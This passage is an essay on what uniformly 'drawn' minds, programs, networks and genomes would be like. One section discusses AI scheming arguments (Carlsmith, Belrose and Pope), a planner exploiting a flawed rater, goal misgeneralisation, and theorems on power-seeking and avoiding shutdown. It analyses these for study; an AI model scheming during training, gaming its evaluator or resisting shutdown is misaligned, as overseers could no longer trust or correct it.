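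"Quickly" is misleading, though, because Calude and Stay's argument applies to a 100-bit program only after about 2²⁰⁵ steps. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 10²⁶ times the age of the universe to run that many. Late stopping times are also unsurprisingly rare for programs of a fixed length. There are only 2¹⁰⁰ programs of 100 bits, and each stops at most once, so they can have at most 2¹⁰⁰ stopping times among infinitely many moments. The argument is more useful for programs of all lengths together, where this count doesn't work.

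To calculate a probability that a program will stop later, they also have to choose a distribution over times, because ordinary probability has no uniform distribution over all whole numbers. They acknowledge that the answer depends on the machine, because someone could build a universal computer with an instruction that does an enormous amount of work in one step, or a computer that wastes a huge number of steps on every instruction.

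The share of programs that ever halt also depends on the machine, just as the last section's results for the lambda calculus and combinatory logic conflicted. For a self-delimiting computer, on which no complete program can be the beginning of another, Calude and Stay show that the share of *N*-bit strings that are halting programs shrinks to zero as *N* grows. For an ordinary universal computer, it stays above some positive number. Bienvenu and colleagues study "optimal" languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. They prove that the share of programs up to a given length that halt does not converge as the length limit rises, so even in a language that meets this reasonable requirement, there is no single figure for how many random programs halt.

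### Random neural networks

A neural network consists of simple units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. One way to draw a network is to choose every weight at random. Even if the draw is uniform over weights, it may not be uniform over behaviours, because many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour.

A single unit shows the effect. Suppose it senses two switches, each on or off. The unit adds up the weights of the switches that are on, adds a fixed number called the bias, and acts if the total is above zero. There are four situations and therefore sixteen possible tables of behaviour. If every table were equally likely, the chance that the unit always does the same thing would be 2/16, or 12.5%. If we instead draw both weights and the bias uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance is 13/24, or about 54%, because a large bias often outweighs both switches. The chance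 that the unit acts only when both switches are on is 1/48, and no choice of weights and bias makes it act only when exactly one switch is on.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied much larger networks, with ten layers of forty units. Each network answered yes or no to all 128 combinations of seven on-off inputs, so 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) tables of answers are possible. The researchers drew the weights 100 million times from a bell curve centred on zero, and estimated each resulting table's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shrink it.

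Any particular simple table was vastly more likely than any particular complex one, but there are far more complex tables, since each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of tables. When the weights came from a narrow bell curve, each extra bit also roughly halved the chance of any particular table. The two effects cancelled out, so the networks were spread almost evenly from simple to complex. A uniform draw over tables would instead almost always give one close to the maximum complexity.

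When the bell curve was eight times as wide, most of the tables drawn were complex. Each of the simplest tables was still about 10²⁵ times as likely as an average table, but that wasn't enough to make up for their small number. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also found that widening the bell curve made complex behaviour much more common in networks that classify handwritten digits.

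The complexity of a random network also depends on the type of unit it uses. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compared many types of network with uniformly drawn weights. One common type of unit, called a ReLU, outputs its total if the total is positive and zero otherwise. Virtually all the random networks built from ReLUs had low complexity, regardless of the number of layers or the size of the weights. In networks built from some other types of unit, complexity rose sharply with more layers or larger weights. The researchers also built a network with no preference for simple patterns. Its random outputs looked like television static, and it was practically useless for learning.

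Whether random networks are "mostly simple" depends on how we measure simplicity. Teney and colleagues found that nearly all random ReLU networks are simple. Mingard and colleagues found an even spread in their narrow bell-curve networks, and ReLU networks behaved much like those. But the two groups measured different things. Teney and colleagues mainly looked at how smoothly a network's output changes as its inputs vary, and a smooth output can still produce a complicated table of yes-or-no answers. Both groups found that random weights can produce far more order than random tables.

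### The chance of drawing one trained network

A network can be orderly without being capable. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance of getting Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, by drawing from the distribution that sets a network's weights before training. It counts any network whose predictions are almost the same as the trained model's, and puts the chance at about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

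The method for estimating the size of the region of similar networks starts at the trained model's weights and moves in a random direction until the predictions have changed too much. It repeats this in many directions and calculates the region's size from the distances. This is difficult with millions of weights, because a few directions in which the region extends a long way can account for nearly all its size, and a random sample will probably miss them. The simplest version of the method gives answers that are too small by millions of orders of magnitude. An improved version uses information from training to favour directions in which the predictions change slowly.

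They warn that they don't know how close the improved estimate is to the truth, and a calculation supports their caution. The chance that 31 million random 32-bit numbers would exactly match the trained weights is about 1 in 10^299,000,000. That is much higher than their estimate, even though theirs includes every network with nearly the same predictions. Either the estimate is far too low, or the distribution they drew from makes weights like the trained model's especially unlikely.

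The comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute numbers. The region of similar networks shrank as Pythia learned, so a random draw would be less likely to produce the trained model than one of its earlier versions. Scherlis and Belrose also examined an image classifier that researchers had deliberately trained to do badly on some images outside its training set. Its region was smaller than a normally trained classifier's, which suggests that a random draw is more likely to produce a network that does well on new images than one that doesn't.

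All these figures are for networks that behave almost exactly like one particular model. The chance of drawing a network that writes as well as that model is at least as high, and could be much higher, because other networks could write as well in different ways.

### How rare is a given kind of mind?

The same distinction matters for a rough estimate from an online discussion about running random programs. It puts the share of random bit strings that would produce a mind in terrible agony at about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the complexity, in bits, of the idea "a mind in terrible agony". If K is 500, the share is about 10⁻¹⁵¹. No ordinary harm is bad enough to make up for such a small chance, since making a harm a billion times worse would offset only about 30 of the 500 bits.

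The estimate rests on a confusion between the complexity of an idea and the length of a program. Suppose that a program of *L* bits runs a mind in agony, and that the computer ignores anything after the program's end. Every string that begins with those *L* bits runs the same mind, so at least a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of all long strings run it. Other programs may also run minds in agony and add to this fraction, so the length of one program gives only a lower limit on how common such minds are.

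A property can be both simple to describe and common. "Begins with a 1" is only a few words long, and half of all strings have this property. "Cannot be compressed by more than ten bits" is almost as short, and it is true of more than 99.9% of strings.

A short description can guarantee that a property isn't too rare. Suppose a 500-bit program could correctly tell whether any design was a mind in agony. We could add a short routine that checks every design in order and runs the first one that qualifies. If the whole program took 600 bits, a fraction of at least 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ of random strings would run a mind in agony. The original estimate is more accurate for a single exact output, which is the idea behind the universal distribution, but "a mind in agony" covers an enormous variety of minds.

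Minds that suffer could still be too rare to worry about. Every known mind that suffers has a complicated brain, and if no simple program can suffer, random strings might almost never produce suffering. But showing this would require an upper limit on how many strings do, and nobody knows how to calculate one.

### Running quantum noise as a program

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch imagines using quantum events to set every bit in a powerful computer's memory to 0 or 1 at random, and then switching the computer on. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum measurement happens in some branch of reality. Every program that fits in the memory would therefore run in some branch, including programs for people in every possible state of suffering. Deutsch asks whether switching on the computer would be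 the worst crime ever committed, merely inadvisable, or innocent.

If many-worlds is true, all 2ⁿ possible contents of an *n*-bit memory would exist, each in a set of branches with the same total weight. Physicists use these weights as probabilities. Anyone who values outcomes in proportion to their weights should treat Deutsch's computer exactly like one that runs a single random string in a single world. Whether it is safe to switch on then depends on the share of strings that produce suffering.

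Some people find this hard to accept, because the person in agony would definitely exist and a small weight wouldn't make the pain any milder. But if weights don't matter, it is hard to see what harm switching on Deutsch's computer would do. Quantum events can lead to almost anything that physics allows, so each of these programs presumably already runs by accident on a computer in some branch. Switching on Deutsch's computer would only give those programs more weight. A critic who thinks the extra weight makes switching it on a crime has to accept that weight matters, and therefore that a tiny weight counts for very little.

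### A person with a random genome

One can also draw uniformly from variations on a design known to work, such as the human genome. People's genomes differ at many sites, and most of these sites have two versions of the DNA, which may be common or rare. A creator could make a human embryo by tossing a fair coin at every known variable site to choose the version in each parent's copy, with a separate toss for each copy.

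*A global reference for human genetic variation* (1000 Genomes Project, 2015) reports about 88 million variants in the genomes of 2,504 people from 26 populations. About 64 million of these variants have a frequency below 0.5%. If a fair coin flip decided whether each of the embryo's two copies carried a variant, every variant would have a 75% chance of appearing in at least one copy, however rare it is in people.

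The Genome Aggregation Database (gnomAD) lists variants from a larger group of people. In *The mutational constraint spectrum quantified from variation in 141,456 humans* (2020), Karczewski and colleagues identified 443,769 variants in it that probably stop a gene from working.

| | Typical real person | Person drawn by fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that differ from the standard reference genome | 4.1 to 5.0 million | about 66 million |
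| Chance of having a variant whose frequency is 0.1% | about 0.2% | 75% |
| Variants that probably disable a gene | about 150 to 180 | about 333,000 |

With so many coin flips, the number of sites that differ from the reference would usually be within a few thousand of 66 million, so no one would ever draw an embryo in the normal human range. Each copy of the genome would have about 42 million single-letter differences from the reference, more than the roughly 35 million that a 2005 comparison found between the human and chimpanzee genomes.

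The embryo would almost certainly not survive. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, so gnomAD contains an average of about 22 gene-disabling variants per gene. For a gene with 22 such variants, each copy would have about a 1 in 4 million chance of avoiding all of them. Yet every variant in the lottery came from a real person who had lived long enough to give a DNA sample. Even if each part of a design can work somewhere, a random combination of the parts may not work.

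If the creator instead drew each variant at its real frequency, the embryo would have roughly the normal number of differences and would be much more likely to survive. It would still be unusual, because people inherit many neighbouring variants together and drawing each one separately would split them up. But the real frequencies partly reflect which variants people have been able to live with, and flipping a fair coin discards that information. Egan's fictional conceptory avoided this mistake by leaving the most important parts of a mind's seed unchanged.

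The coin-toss lottery also depends on how many people scientists have studied, because studying more people lengthens the list of known variants. A later version of gnomAD lists more than 600 million variants from 76,156 complete genomes. Tossing a coin for each would produce an embryo with over 450 million differences, far more than the earlier list would produce, even though the human species is the same.

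### Drawing until something passes

If most random designs are useless, the creator can keep drawing until one passes her test for being a mind, a method called rejection sampling. If a share *p* of designs pass, she should expect to need 1/*p* draws. To see why, call the expected number of draws *E*. She always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and she has to start again, so *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

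Suppose someone could test 10¹⁸ designs per second for ten billion years. They would test about 3 × 10³⁵ designs, so they could expect one success if at least one design in 3 × 10³⁵ passes. If only one particular program would pass, and the computer ignored anything after the program's end, they could expect to find it only if it were no longer than about 118 bits. If the programs were longer, a very large number of different designs would have to pass.

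The test also largely determines what she gets. Rejection sampling is equivalent to drawing uniformly from the designs that pass. Suppose a lenient test passes one design in 10³⁰, and a stricter test, which also requires long-term memory, passes one in 10⁴⁰. Then only one in ten billion of the designs that pass the lenient test has long-term memory. Two creators who drew from the same designs but disagreed about whether a mind needs long-term memory would therefore produce almost completely different populations.

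In practice, the creator can observe only part of a design's behaviour. Computer scientists face the same problem when they use rejection sampling on neural networks. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues tested Guess and Check, a method that draws random weights until the network gets the training examples right. Scherlis and Belrose report that the networks it found did about as well on new examples as networks trained in the usual way, at least on very simple tasks.

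The method takes many more draws as the number of examples grows. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) compares it with drawing a function completely at random, which has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of getting *n* yes-or-no examples right. Twenty examples would take about a million draws on average, and forty about a trillion. Sampling random networks can take fewer draws when the correct answers follow a simple pattern, but it can also take more when there are few examples, because many random networks give the same answer to everything.

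Passing the test is informative only if the draw favours the right kind of pattern. Mingard and colleagues considered tables drawn uniformly from all those that gave the right answers for 64 of the 128 combinations of inputs. These roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ tables include every possible set of answers for the other 64 combinations, so they did no better than chance on those. Networks trained on the same 64 answers did much better when the correct table was simple. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves that if Guess and Check uses enough examples, and a small enough network could have produced the correct answers, most of the random networks that pass will also do well on new examples.

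This is a serious problem for a creator who tests for minds by asking questions. If she draws tables of behaviour uniformly, a table that answers a thousand questions like a thoughtful person will still behave randomly in every other situation. Drawing programs instead may not help much. A program that just stores a thousand yes-or-no answers needs little more than a thousand bits. If the shortest program for a real mind that could pass needs a million bits, strings that begin with the stored-answer program are nearly 2^999,000 times as common as strings that begin with that mind's program. Many other programs may also produce minds, but it would take an astronomical number of them to make up the difference.

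Keeping the questions secret until after the draw wouldn't solve this, because a random list of answers is as likely to match one set of a thousand questions as another. Asking more questions would solve it. If that one mind's program were the only competitor, she would need about a million questions before lists of answers stopped being more common than that program. But she would have to run each candidate to question it, and running a mind's program instantiates that mind, so some of the candidates she rejected might have been minds.

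## What abilities and goals would the drawn minds have?

Suppose the creator's test works, so that every design she keeps is a mind. She will want to know what most of these minds can do and what they want. Several writers argue that if far more designs have a property than lack it, a drawn mind will probably have it. This is correct in a uniform lottery, as long as the things counted are the things drawn. But some well-known arguments of this kind don't establish which group is larger, and others rely on counts of goals or behaviours when something else is being drawn.

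### What two to the trillion can prove

In the 2008 essay that contains his map of minds, Yudkowsky considers all the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. He argues that a claim about all of them has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. He concludes that we should be reluctant to say that all minds do something, or that none do. *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes the same argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices.

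A "chance" here is a design that might be a counterexample, and even a huge number of such designs may not include an actual counterexample. For example, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts, so the claim that no mind in the set can do this is true however many minds the set contains. The argument is more convincing for ordinary traits, because we can often construct an exception. If a mind expects the future to resemble the past, adding a part that reverses its predictions produces a mind that expects the future to be different.

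This argument supports the claim that exceptions exist, but not that they are common. There are about 10^301,029,995,664 strings of up to a trillion bits. Suppose they all encoded minds, and 10^300,000,000,000 of those minds lacked curiosity. These counterexamples to "all minds are curious" would make up only one mind in 10^1,029,995,664, so the creator would almost certainly never draw one. Arbital allows that most designs may share some properties, and suggests only that someone who dislikes such a property might find an unusual design without it. That is useful to an engineer who can search for the design, but not to a creator who has to accept whatever she draws.

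Constructing exceptions doesn't show how common they are either. In an infinite list, pairing every ordinary predictor with a reversed one doesn't establish a proportion, for the same reason as with the even numbers. Suppose instead that designs have a maximum length, and that the part that reverses predictions takes 1,000 bits. That part can be added only to designs at least 1,000 bits shorter than the maximum, and almost all designs are much closer to the maximum than that. The construction then guarantees only about one reversed predictor for every 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ordinary ones. There could be many more, but we would need another argument to show it.

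### Are most possible minds more intelligent than humans?

Ziesche and Yampolskiy claim that most possible minds are more intelligent than humans. For an infinite list of minds, "most" has no definite meaning without an order or a measure. A cut-off gives it a meaning, but their argument still doesn't establish the claim. If human minds can perform few enough of the possible cognitive algorithms, most minds are outside the human range, but a mind can be outside that range because it is less intelligent. A mind can also be better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, in which case it may have no single level of intelligence to compare.

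To find out which minds are in the majority, we would have to compare the sizes of the groups. If files can contain unused bits, a mind with a short program appears in an enormous number of files, so it is much more likely to be drawn than a mind with a long one. A mind with a short program could still be very capable. It could try every possible plan in a simulated world and choose the best, which would work very well if it had unlimited time. If it had to act within a second, it might do worse than a mouse. Whether highly intelligent minds are common could therefore depend on how much time the creator allows for each decision, which the designs don't specify.

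### Any intelligence with any goal

A final goal is something a mind wants for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, because it treats intelligence and final goals as independent axes.

A chess program shows why it is plausible that a mind's intelligence and goals are largely independent. The program searches for moves that lead to positions with high scores. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search works just as well for trying to lose. There are exceptions, because a mind can only want what it can represent. A mouse, for example, can't want to prove a theorem about prime numbers. Gyges accepts the basic thesis as roughly correct despite such exceptions in *Counting Arguments and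 AI*, a critical essay on predictions of AI catastrophe.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so we can't use it to work out how common each combination is. Suppose that 499 of 1,000 minds are clever and kind, 499 are dim and cruel, one is clever and cruel, and one is dim and kind. Every combination exists, but a clever mind drawn at random is almost certain to be kind. Even if intelligence and kindness were statistically independent, we wouldn't know whether kind minds were common.

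Gyges argues that people who predict catastrophe often treat a possible outcome as a probable one without noticing. Gyges quotes one statement of the thesis, a warning about a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function", meaning that its preferences are drawn at random. Gyges compares this to the creationist argument that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. Creationists calculate the chance of getting the whole protein in one draw, but evolution modifies proteins that already work. The proteins that detect red and green light in human eyes, for example, are about 96% similar. Engineers also start from existing systems and human data, so Gyges thinks the size of the space of possible minds reveals little about what they will build.

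This criticism is strong against a forecast that treats engineering as a random draw, but it doesn't apply to a forecast for the creation lottery, because the creator really does draw at random and gives up the advantages that engineers have. Her remaining difficulty is working out which goals are common among the designs.

In one online exchange about the thesis, a defender imagines a powerful AI that chooses a constitution for the whole Earth by drawing uniformly from all 10,000-word English texts that could serve as one. Few people would look forward to the result, which suggests that most such constitutions are bad. A critic replies that "random" can mean either that nobody has determined the outcome or that every possibility is equally likely. Only the second meaning lets us infer that what is true of most possibilities is probably true of the outcome. If we don't know what an AI company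 will build, its product is random in the first sense, and anyone who treats it as random in the second sense has to argue for that.

### Counting the goals of trained systems

The most detailed dispute about counting concerns AI systems that people train. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly makes small changes to a network's weights that improve its score. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asks whether this method could produce a schemer, a system that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

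Suppose the trainers reward a system for collecting gold coins. To score well without scheming, it needs a fairly specific goal. It could want the coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything over the long term, such as paperclips or happiness, because collecting coins now might stop the trainers from changing its goals. More goals would therefore lead a system to scheme than to score well without scheming. According to the counting argument, this means that training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal.

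Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously but doesn't accept this strict version. He notes that the space of goals seems to be infinite, so "more" requires a measure. The argument also assumes that training is equally likely to select any system that scores well, but training might favour one class of systems over another. He compares this to predicting where Bob will eat. Even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may well choose Mexican food if he prefers it. If we don't know his tastes, it may be more sensible to assign equal odds to each type of food than to each restaurant.

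Training might easily overcome even an enormous majority of schemers. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each training step can at least halve the range of goals, a hundred extra steps would cancel this advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million. But both kinds of system score well, so something other than the basic score has to favor the honest one. He suggests that the extra computation a schemer spends on its plans might count against it.

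He is more persuaded by a weaker argument, which he calls "hazy". There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to think training would avoid it. He admits the argument is informal and unprincipled.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) respond with a parody about a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to each question. The network trains on only 992 questions, which leaves about 10^430,096,561 assignments that agree with its training examples. On average, these get one in 19,999 of the other questions right. If counting were a good guide, the network would learn nothing useful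 about addition, but real networks trained on this task learn to answer new questions.

A network can fit its training examples and fail on others. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks by rewarding them for bad answers outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on others, although many had weights close to those of good networks. Ordinary training avoids these nearby bad networks, which is strong evidence that it doesn't choose uniformly among all the functions that fit the training examples.

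A defender of the original argument could say that goals differ from behaviour because they cause it. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle of indifference only to the most fundamental variables in an explanation. If a mind had a separate slot for its goal, and everything it did followed from that goal, his rule might allow us to count goals even though we shouldn't count behaviours.

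Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's rule, and they also doubt that trained systems have such a slot. They think attributing a goal to a system is a way of summarising its behaviour. Their example is a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many surgical plans, then picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it considered enough plans, it might choose one in which the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. That plan would exploit a flaw in the second program, but it wouldn't involve taking over the hospital. Someone who found "avoid lawsuits" written inside the planner and used it to predict the planner's behaviour would be wrong.

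They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody refutes the strict counting argument, but removing a reason to expect scheming doesn't show that it is nearly impossible. A figure that low needs separate evidence. One argument they offer, but only sketch, is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly on noticing an opportunity.

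A video-game experiment raised in the discussion of their essay partly supports both sides. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system still ran to the right. It had learned the wrong goal, as people who worry about training would expect. But the goal was simple and closely related to the intended one, and placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels was enough to correct it. If training had selected uniformly from all the behaviours that fitted the original levels, such a small change would still have left an astronomical number of strange behaviours to select from.

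### Counting programs or weights instead

Several people replied that the parody fails because it counts functions when it should count programs. In the addition example, a program that stores the 992 answers separately needs about 14 bits for each, or roughly 14,000 bits. Suppose a program for addition needs only 1,000 bits, and each program sits in a million-bit file whose remaining bits are ignored. Then about 2^13,000 times as many files contain the addition program as contain the stored answers, so a uniform draw from files that pass the test favours correct addition.

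This way of counting programs favours whichever solution takes fewer bits, which isn't always the one we want. In the last section, it made stored answers far more common than a real mind because the mind's program was much longer than the list of answers.

One comment on Belrose and Pope's essay uses this to rebuild the argument for schemers. A design that reads its goal from random bits is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness as the goal. The shorter design leaves more of the file free, so more files implement it. On this view, counting designs is the same argument as preferring simple ones.

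In a simple model, whether schemers outnumber honest minds depends on how many bits each design must specify. Suppose both designs share the same planning machinery. The honest design needs a further *g* bits to specify the intended goal. The schemer needs *s* bits of extra machinery for deception, but works with almost any goal. Among files of a fixed length, schemers are then 2^(*g* − *s*) times as common as honest designs. If *g* is 80 and *s* is 50, there are about a billion schemers for every honest mind. If the values are swapped, honest minds outnumber schemers by the same factor. Nobody knows either number, and both depend on the programming language.

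People disagree about whether *s* should count at all. Deception seems to require more machinery than honesty, but any highly capable mind might already be able to plan far ahead and model other minds. If the creator keeps only minds with those abilities, the minds she keeps will already have most of the machinery that a schemer needs. A stricter intelligence test could then make schemers a larger share of the minds that pass, even though it does not test for goals.

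For neural networks, counting settings of the weights may be better, since training changes the weights. Carlsmith discusses a hypothesis from Mingard and colleagues that training behaves roughly like rejection sampling from the distribution engineers use to set the initial weights. If so, predicting the result wouldn't require the principle of indifference, because the training procedure already specifies that distribution. If training instead resembles evolution, which can reach only designs with a suitable series of intermediate steps, the share of good networks could be a poor guide to what training produces.

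Scherlis and Belrose (2025) compared image classifiers and found that the normally trained one occupied the larger region of weight space. This fits the view that useful generalisation is common among the networks that pass, but they didn't measure how much of the space schemers would occupy.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (forum post, May 2026) compares AI goals to Bertrand's chords. To count goals, we have to simplify complicated minds into points in a space of goals, and different simplifications change the apparent proportions. The post compares this to the Mercator map, which makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

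One commenter responds that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any reasonable space, unless someone built very specific information into the space. The post's author calls this a counting argument about counting arguments, since "almost any" requires a measure over spaces. The author adds that perhaps only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet many real animals that intelligent have legs because evolution favours legs.

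The example is a good answer to someone who forecasts the results of a selection process by counting alone. But it should worry a creator who draws minds uniformly, since a uniform draw over DNA sequences would presumably produce hardly any legs. The commenter's point is also more useful to her than to a forecaster. If friendly goals had a tiny share under every description she might plausibly use, she could expect few friendly minds whichever she chose. But she would have to check each description, and in the model with *g* and *s*, small changes can reverse the result.

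### Goals that favour keeping options open

A theorem about "most" goals avoids some of these problems by defining exactly what it counts. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues studied agents that choose actions to maximise a reward, using reward functions that give a number to each state the agent can be in. They proved that, in many environments, keeping more options available is best under most reward functions.

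Suppose an agent first moves left or right. Moving left leads to outcome A. Moving right lets it choose between B and C. If the outcomes have the values 1, 2 and 3 in some order, there are six possibilities:

| Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |

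Moving right is best in four of the six cases. This holds for any three different values, because the agent should move left only if A has the highest value. If moving right let the agent choose among a million outcomes, moving left would be best in only one case out of 1,000,001.

"Most" in the theorem refers to permutations of a reward function, which are all the ways of rearranging its values among the outcomes. If the agent cares enough about the long run, and the options on one side include a copy of those on the other, then for any reward function, at least as many permutations favour the larger side as the smaller one. The theorem doesn't need a measure over all reward functions, because it compares each function only with its own permutations.

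The count doesn't show that each rearrangement is equally likely in a real agent. If people nearly always build agents that value A most, nearly all agents will move left. Turner has since warned against using such results to predict what trained AI systems will do. The count also depends on what we treat as separate outcomes. Suppose A means being switched off, and we treat being switched off in the morning, at noon and at night as separate outcomes that the agent can choose between. Left now leads to three outcomes and right to two, so left is best in three fifths of the rearrangements.

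In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines how an instrumentally rational agent with random desires would choose. He finds that it is somewhat more likely to preserve those desires, to make choices that give it more choices later, and to leave less to chance. But he finds no similar tendency towards some other behaviours that Bostrom predicted, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe.

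A simple example illustrates the preference for leaving less to chance. Suppose an agent can have A for certain, have D for certain, or flip a coin between B and C, and the four outcomes have the values 1 to 4 in a random order. If the agent judges the coin flip by its average value, the flip is the best option only when B and C have the two highest values, which happens one time in six. It ties for best another one time in six. If all three options were equally likely to be best, the flip would be best a third of the time.

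A real bias can still be too weak to predict what an agent will do. Suppose one of a hundred doors leads to a choice between two outcomes, and each of the others leads to a single outcome. If every preference ordering of the 101 outcomes is equally likely, the door with two outcomes is twice as likely to be best as any other door, but its chance is still only 2/101, or about 2%.

These results apply to the creation lottery only if the creator draws agents that pursue outcomes, and draws their values in a way that treats the outcomes symmetrically. In the three-outcome example, two thirds of such agents would move right. If she instead created agents by filling in tables of behaviour at random, only half would move right.

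## Would the drawn minds be conscious, and would their lives be good?

Whether a mind feels anything, and whether its life feels good or bad, matters more for the mind itself than the abilities and goals that matter to those living alongside it. Nobody knows what share of uniformly drawn minds would be conscious, because theories of consciousness disagree about which minds are conscious and even about which facts would settle the question.

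### What one would have to check

A functionalist would check how a drawn mind is organised to decide whether it is conscious. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a system with the right computational structures and processes can be conscious, whether it is made of neurons or silicon (*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, 2023). One candidate for the right structure is a global workspace. In Shanahan's account of global workspace theory, we perceive something consciously when its influence spreads through the whole brain by a kind of broadcast, while unconscious processing stays local.

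A creator who accepted the theory would have to look for a broadcast mechanism in each design and decide how elaborate it must be. A programmer can write a crude one in a few lines, as a block of memory that every part of the program reads. Consciousness could be common among the drawn minds if that is enough, but very rare if it requires something like the brain's version. Bostrom and Shulman note that many theories, read literally, imply that very simple systems are conscious to some degree. They suspect that either the theories or the literal readings are wrong, and that significant consciousness takes a lot of computation.

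If consciousness requires living tissue, whether a drawn mind is conscious depends partly on what it is made of. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, summarise why several philosophers doubt that a silicon chip could replace a neuron. A neuron's activity depends on the exact length of its fibres, on tens of thousands of channels in its membrane, on blood flow, and on nitric oxide that passes freely through cell membranes. Anything that reproduced all these effects would probably have to be another neuron. If every kind of consciousness depends on such details, a creator who runs the drawn programs on ordinary computers will get no conscious minds, whichever programs are drawn.

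Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that *humanlike* consciousness may need something very like human neurons, but they see no reason to conclude that every kind of consciousness does. They disagree about computer chips. Without a reason to think that chips can support consciousness, Pober assumes they can't, while Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to exclude them.

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. Two computers with different wiring could therefore run Nora's program and differ in how conscious they are. An ordinary computer has the same wiring whichever program it runs, so the theory's supporters generally expect it to have very little consciousness with any of them. In their view, the creator's choice of machine matters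 far more than which design she draws. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it lets a system have any amount of consciousness, high or low, regardless of its psychological capacities.

Other philosophers think that mental states require the right kind of history. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of himself that forms by chance. On such views, Swampman has no mind. Every mind in the lottery also originates by chance, so on the strictest of these views, none of them would be conscious at the start, even if the draw produced Nora's exact program.

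### From aliens to random designs

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) try to reach a conclusion about unfamiliar minds without relying on any of these theories. They call a being behaviourally sophisticated if it can pursue goals, communicate and cooperate in complex ways. They assume that such beings evolve independently at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. They argue that if only a few of these beings were conscious and humans were among them, we would be inexplicably lucky, as if we lived at the exact centre of the universe. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, we should assume that we aren't special in this way.

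This shows only that conscious species aren't extremely rare among the sophisticated ones. Pober and Schwitzgebel suggest that we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2% of them were, but less so if 20% were. To conclude that any particular sophisticated alien is probably conscious, they add the premise that a division between conscious and unconscious species should correspond to some important difference between them.

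They make an exception for what they call consciousness mimics. A toy is designed to say "hello" because children will hear it as a greeting, not because the toy intends to greet anyone. When a system resembles a conscious being because of how an audience will react to the resemblance, the resemblance is poor evidence of consciousness. They think this applies to today's language models, whose training rewards them for matching human text.

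If a randomly drawn design resembles a person, it does so by chance, so it isn't a mimic. But if the creator keeps only the designs that answer her questions as a person would, those designs resemble people because she selected them for it. That seems to make them mimics by Schwitzgebel and Pober's definition, with the creator as their audience. She could avoid this by testing for something else, such as success at finding food in a simulated world.

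Even then, the Copernican argument is weaker for random designs than for aliens. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that a system like Nora's table, which acts intelligently by looking up stored responses, could never evolve. The obvious way to behave for millions of years as if you had a long-term memory is to have one. A randomly drawn design has no evolutionary history, and among designs that pass a short test, those that look up stored answers can be far more common than real minds.

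If designs are limited to a trillion bits, none can store separate answers for more than a trillion situations, so one that behaved sensibly in many more than that would have to work out what to do. The creator would then have some reason to treat it like an alien. But she would have to know how it behaves in all those situations, and she can observe only a few of them.

### Does every pleasure have a matching pain?

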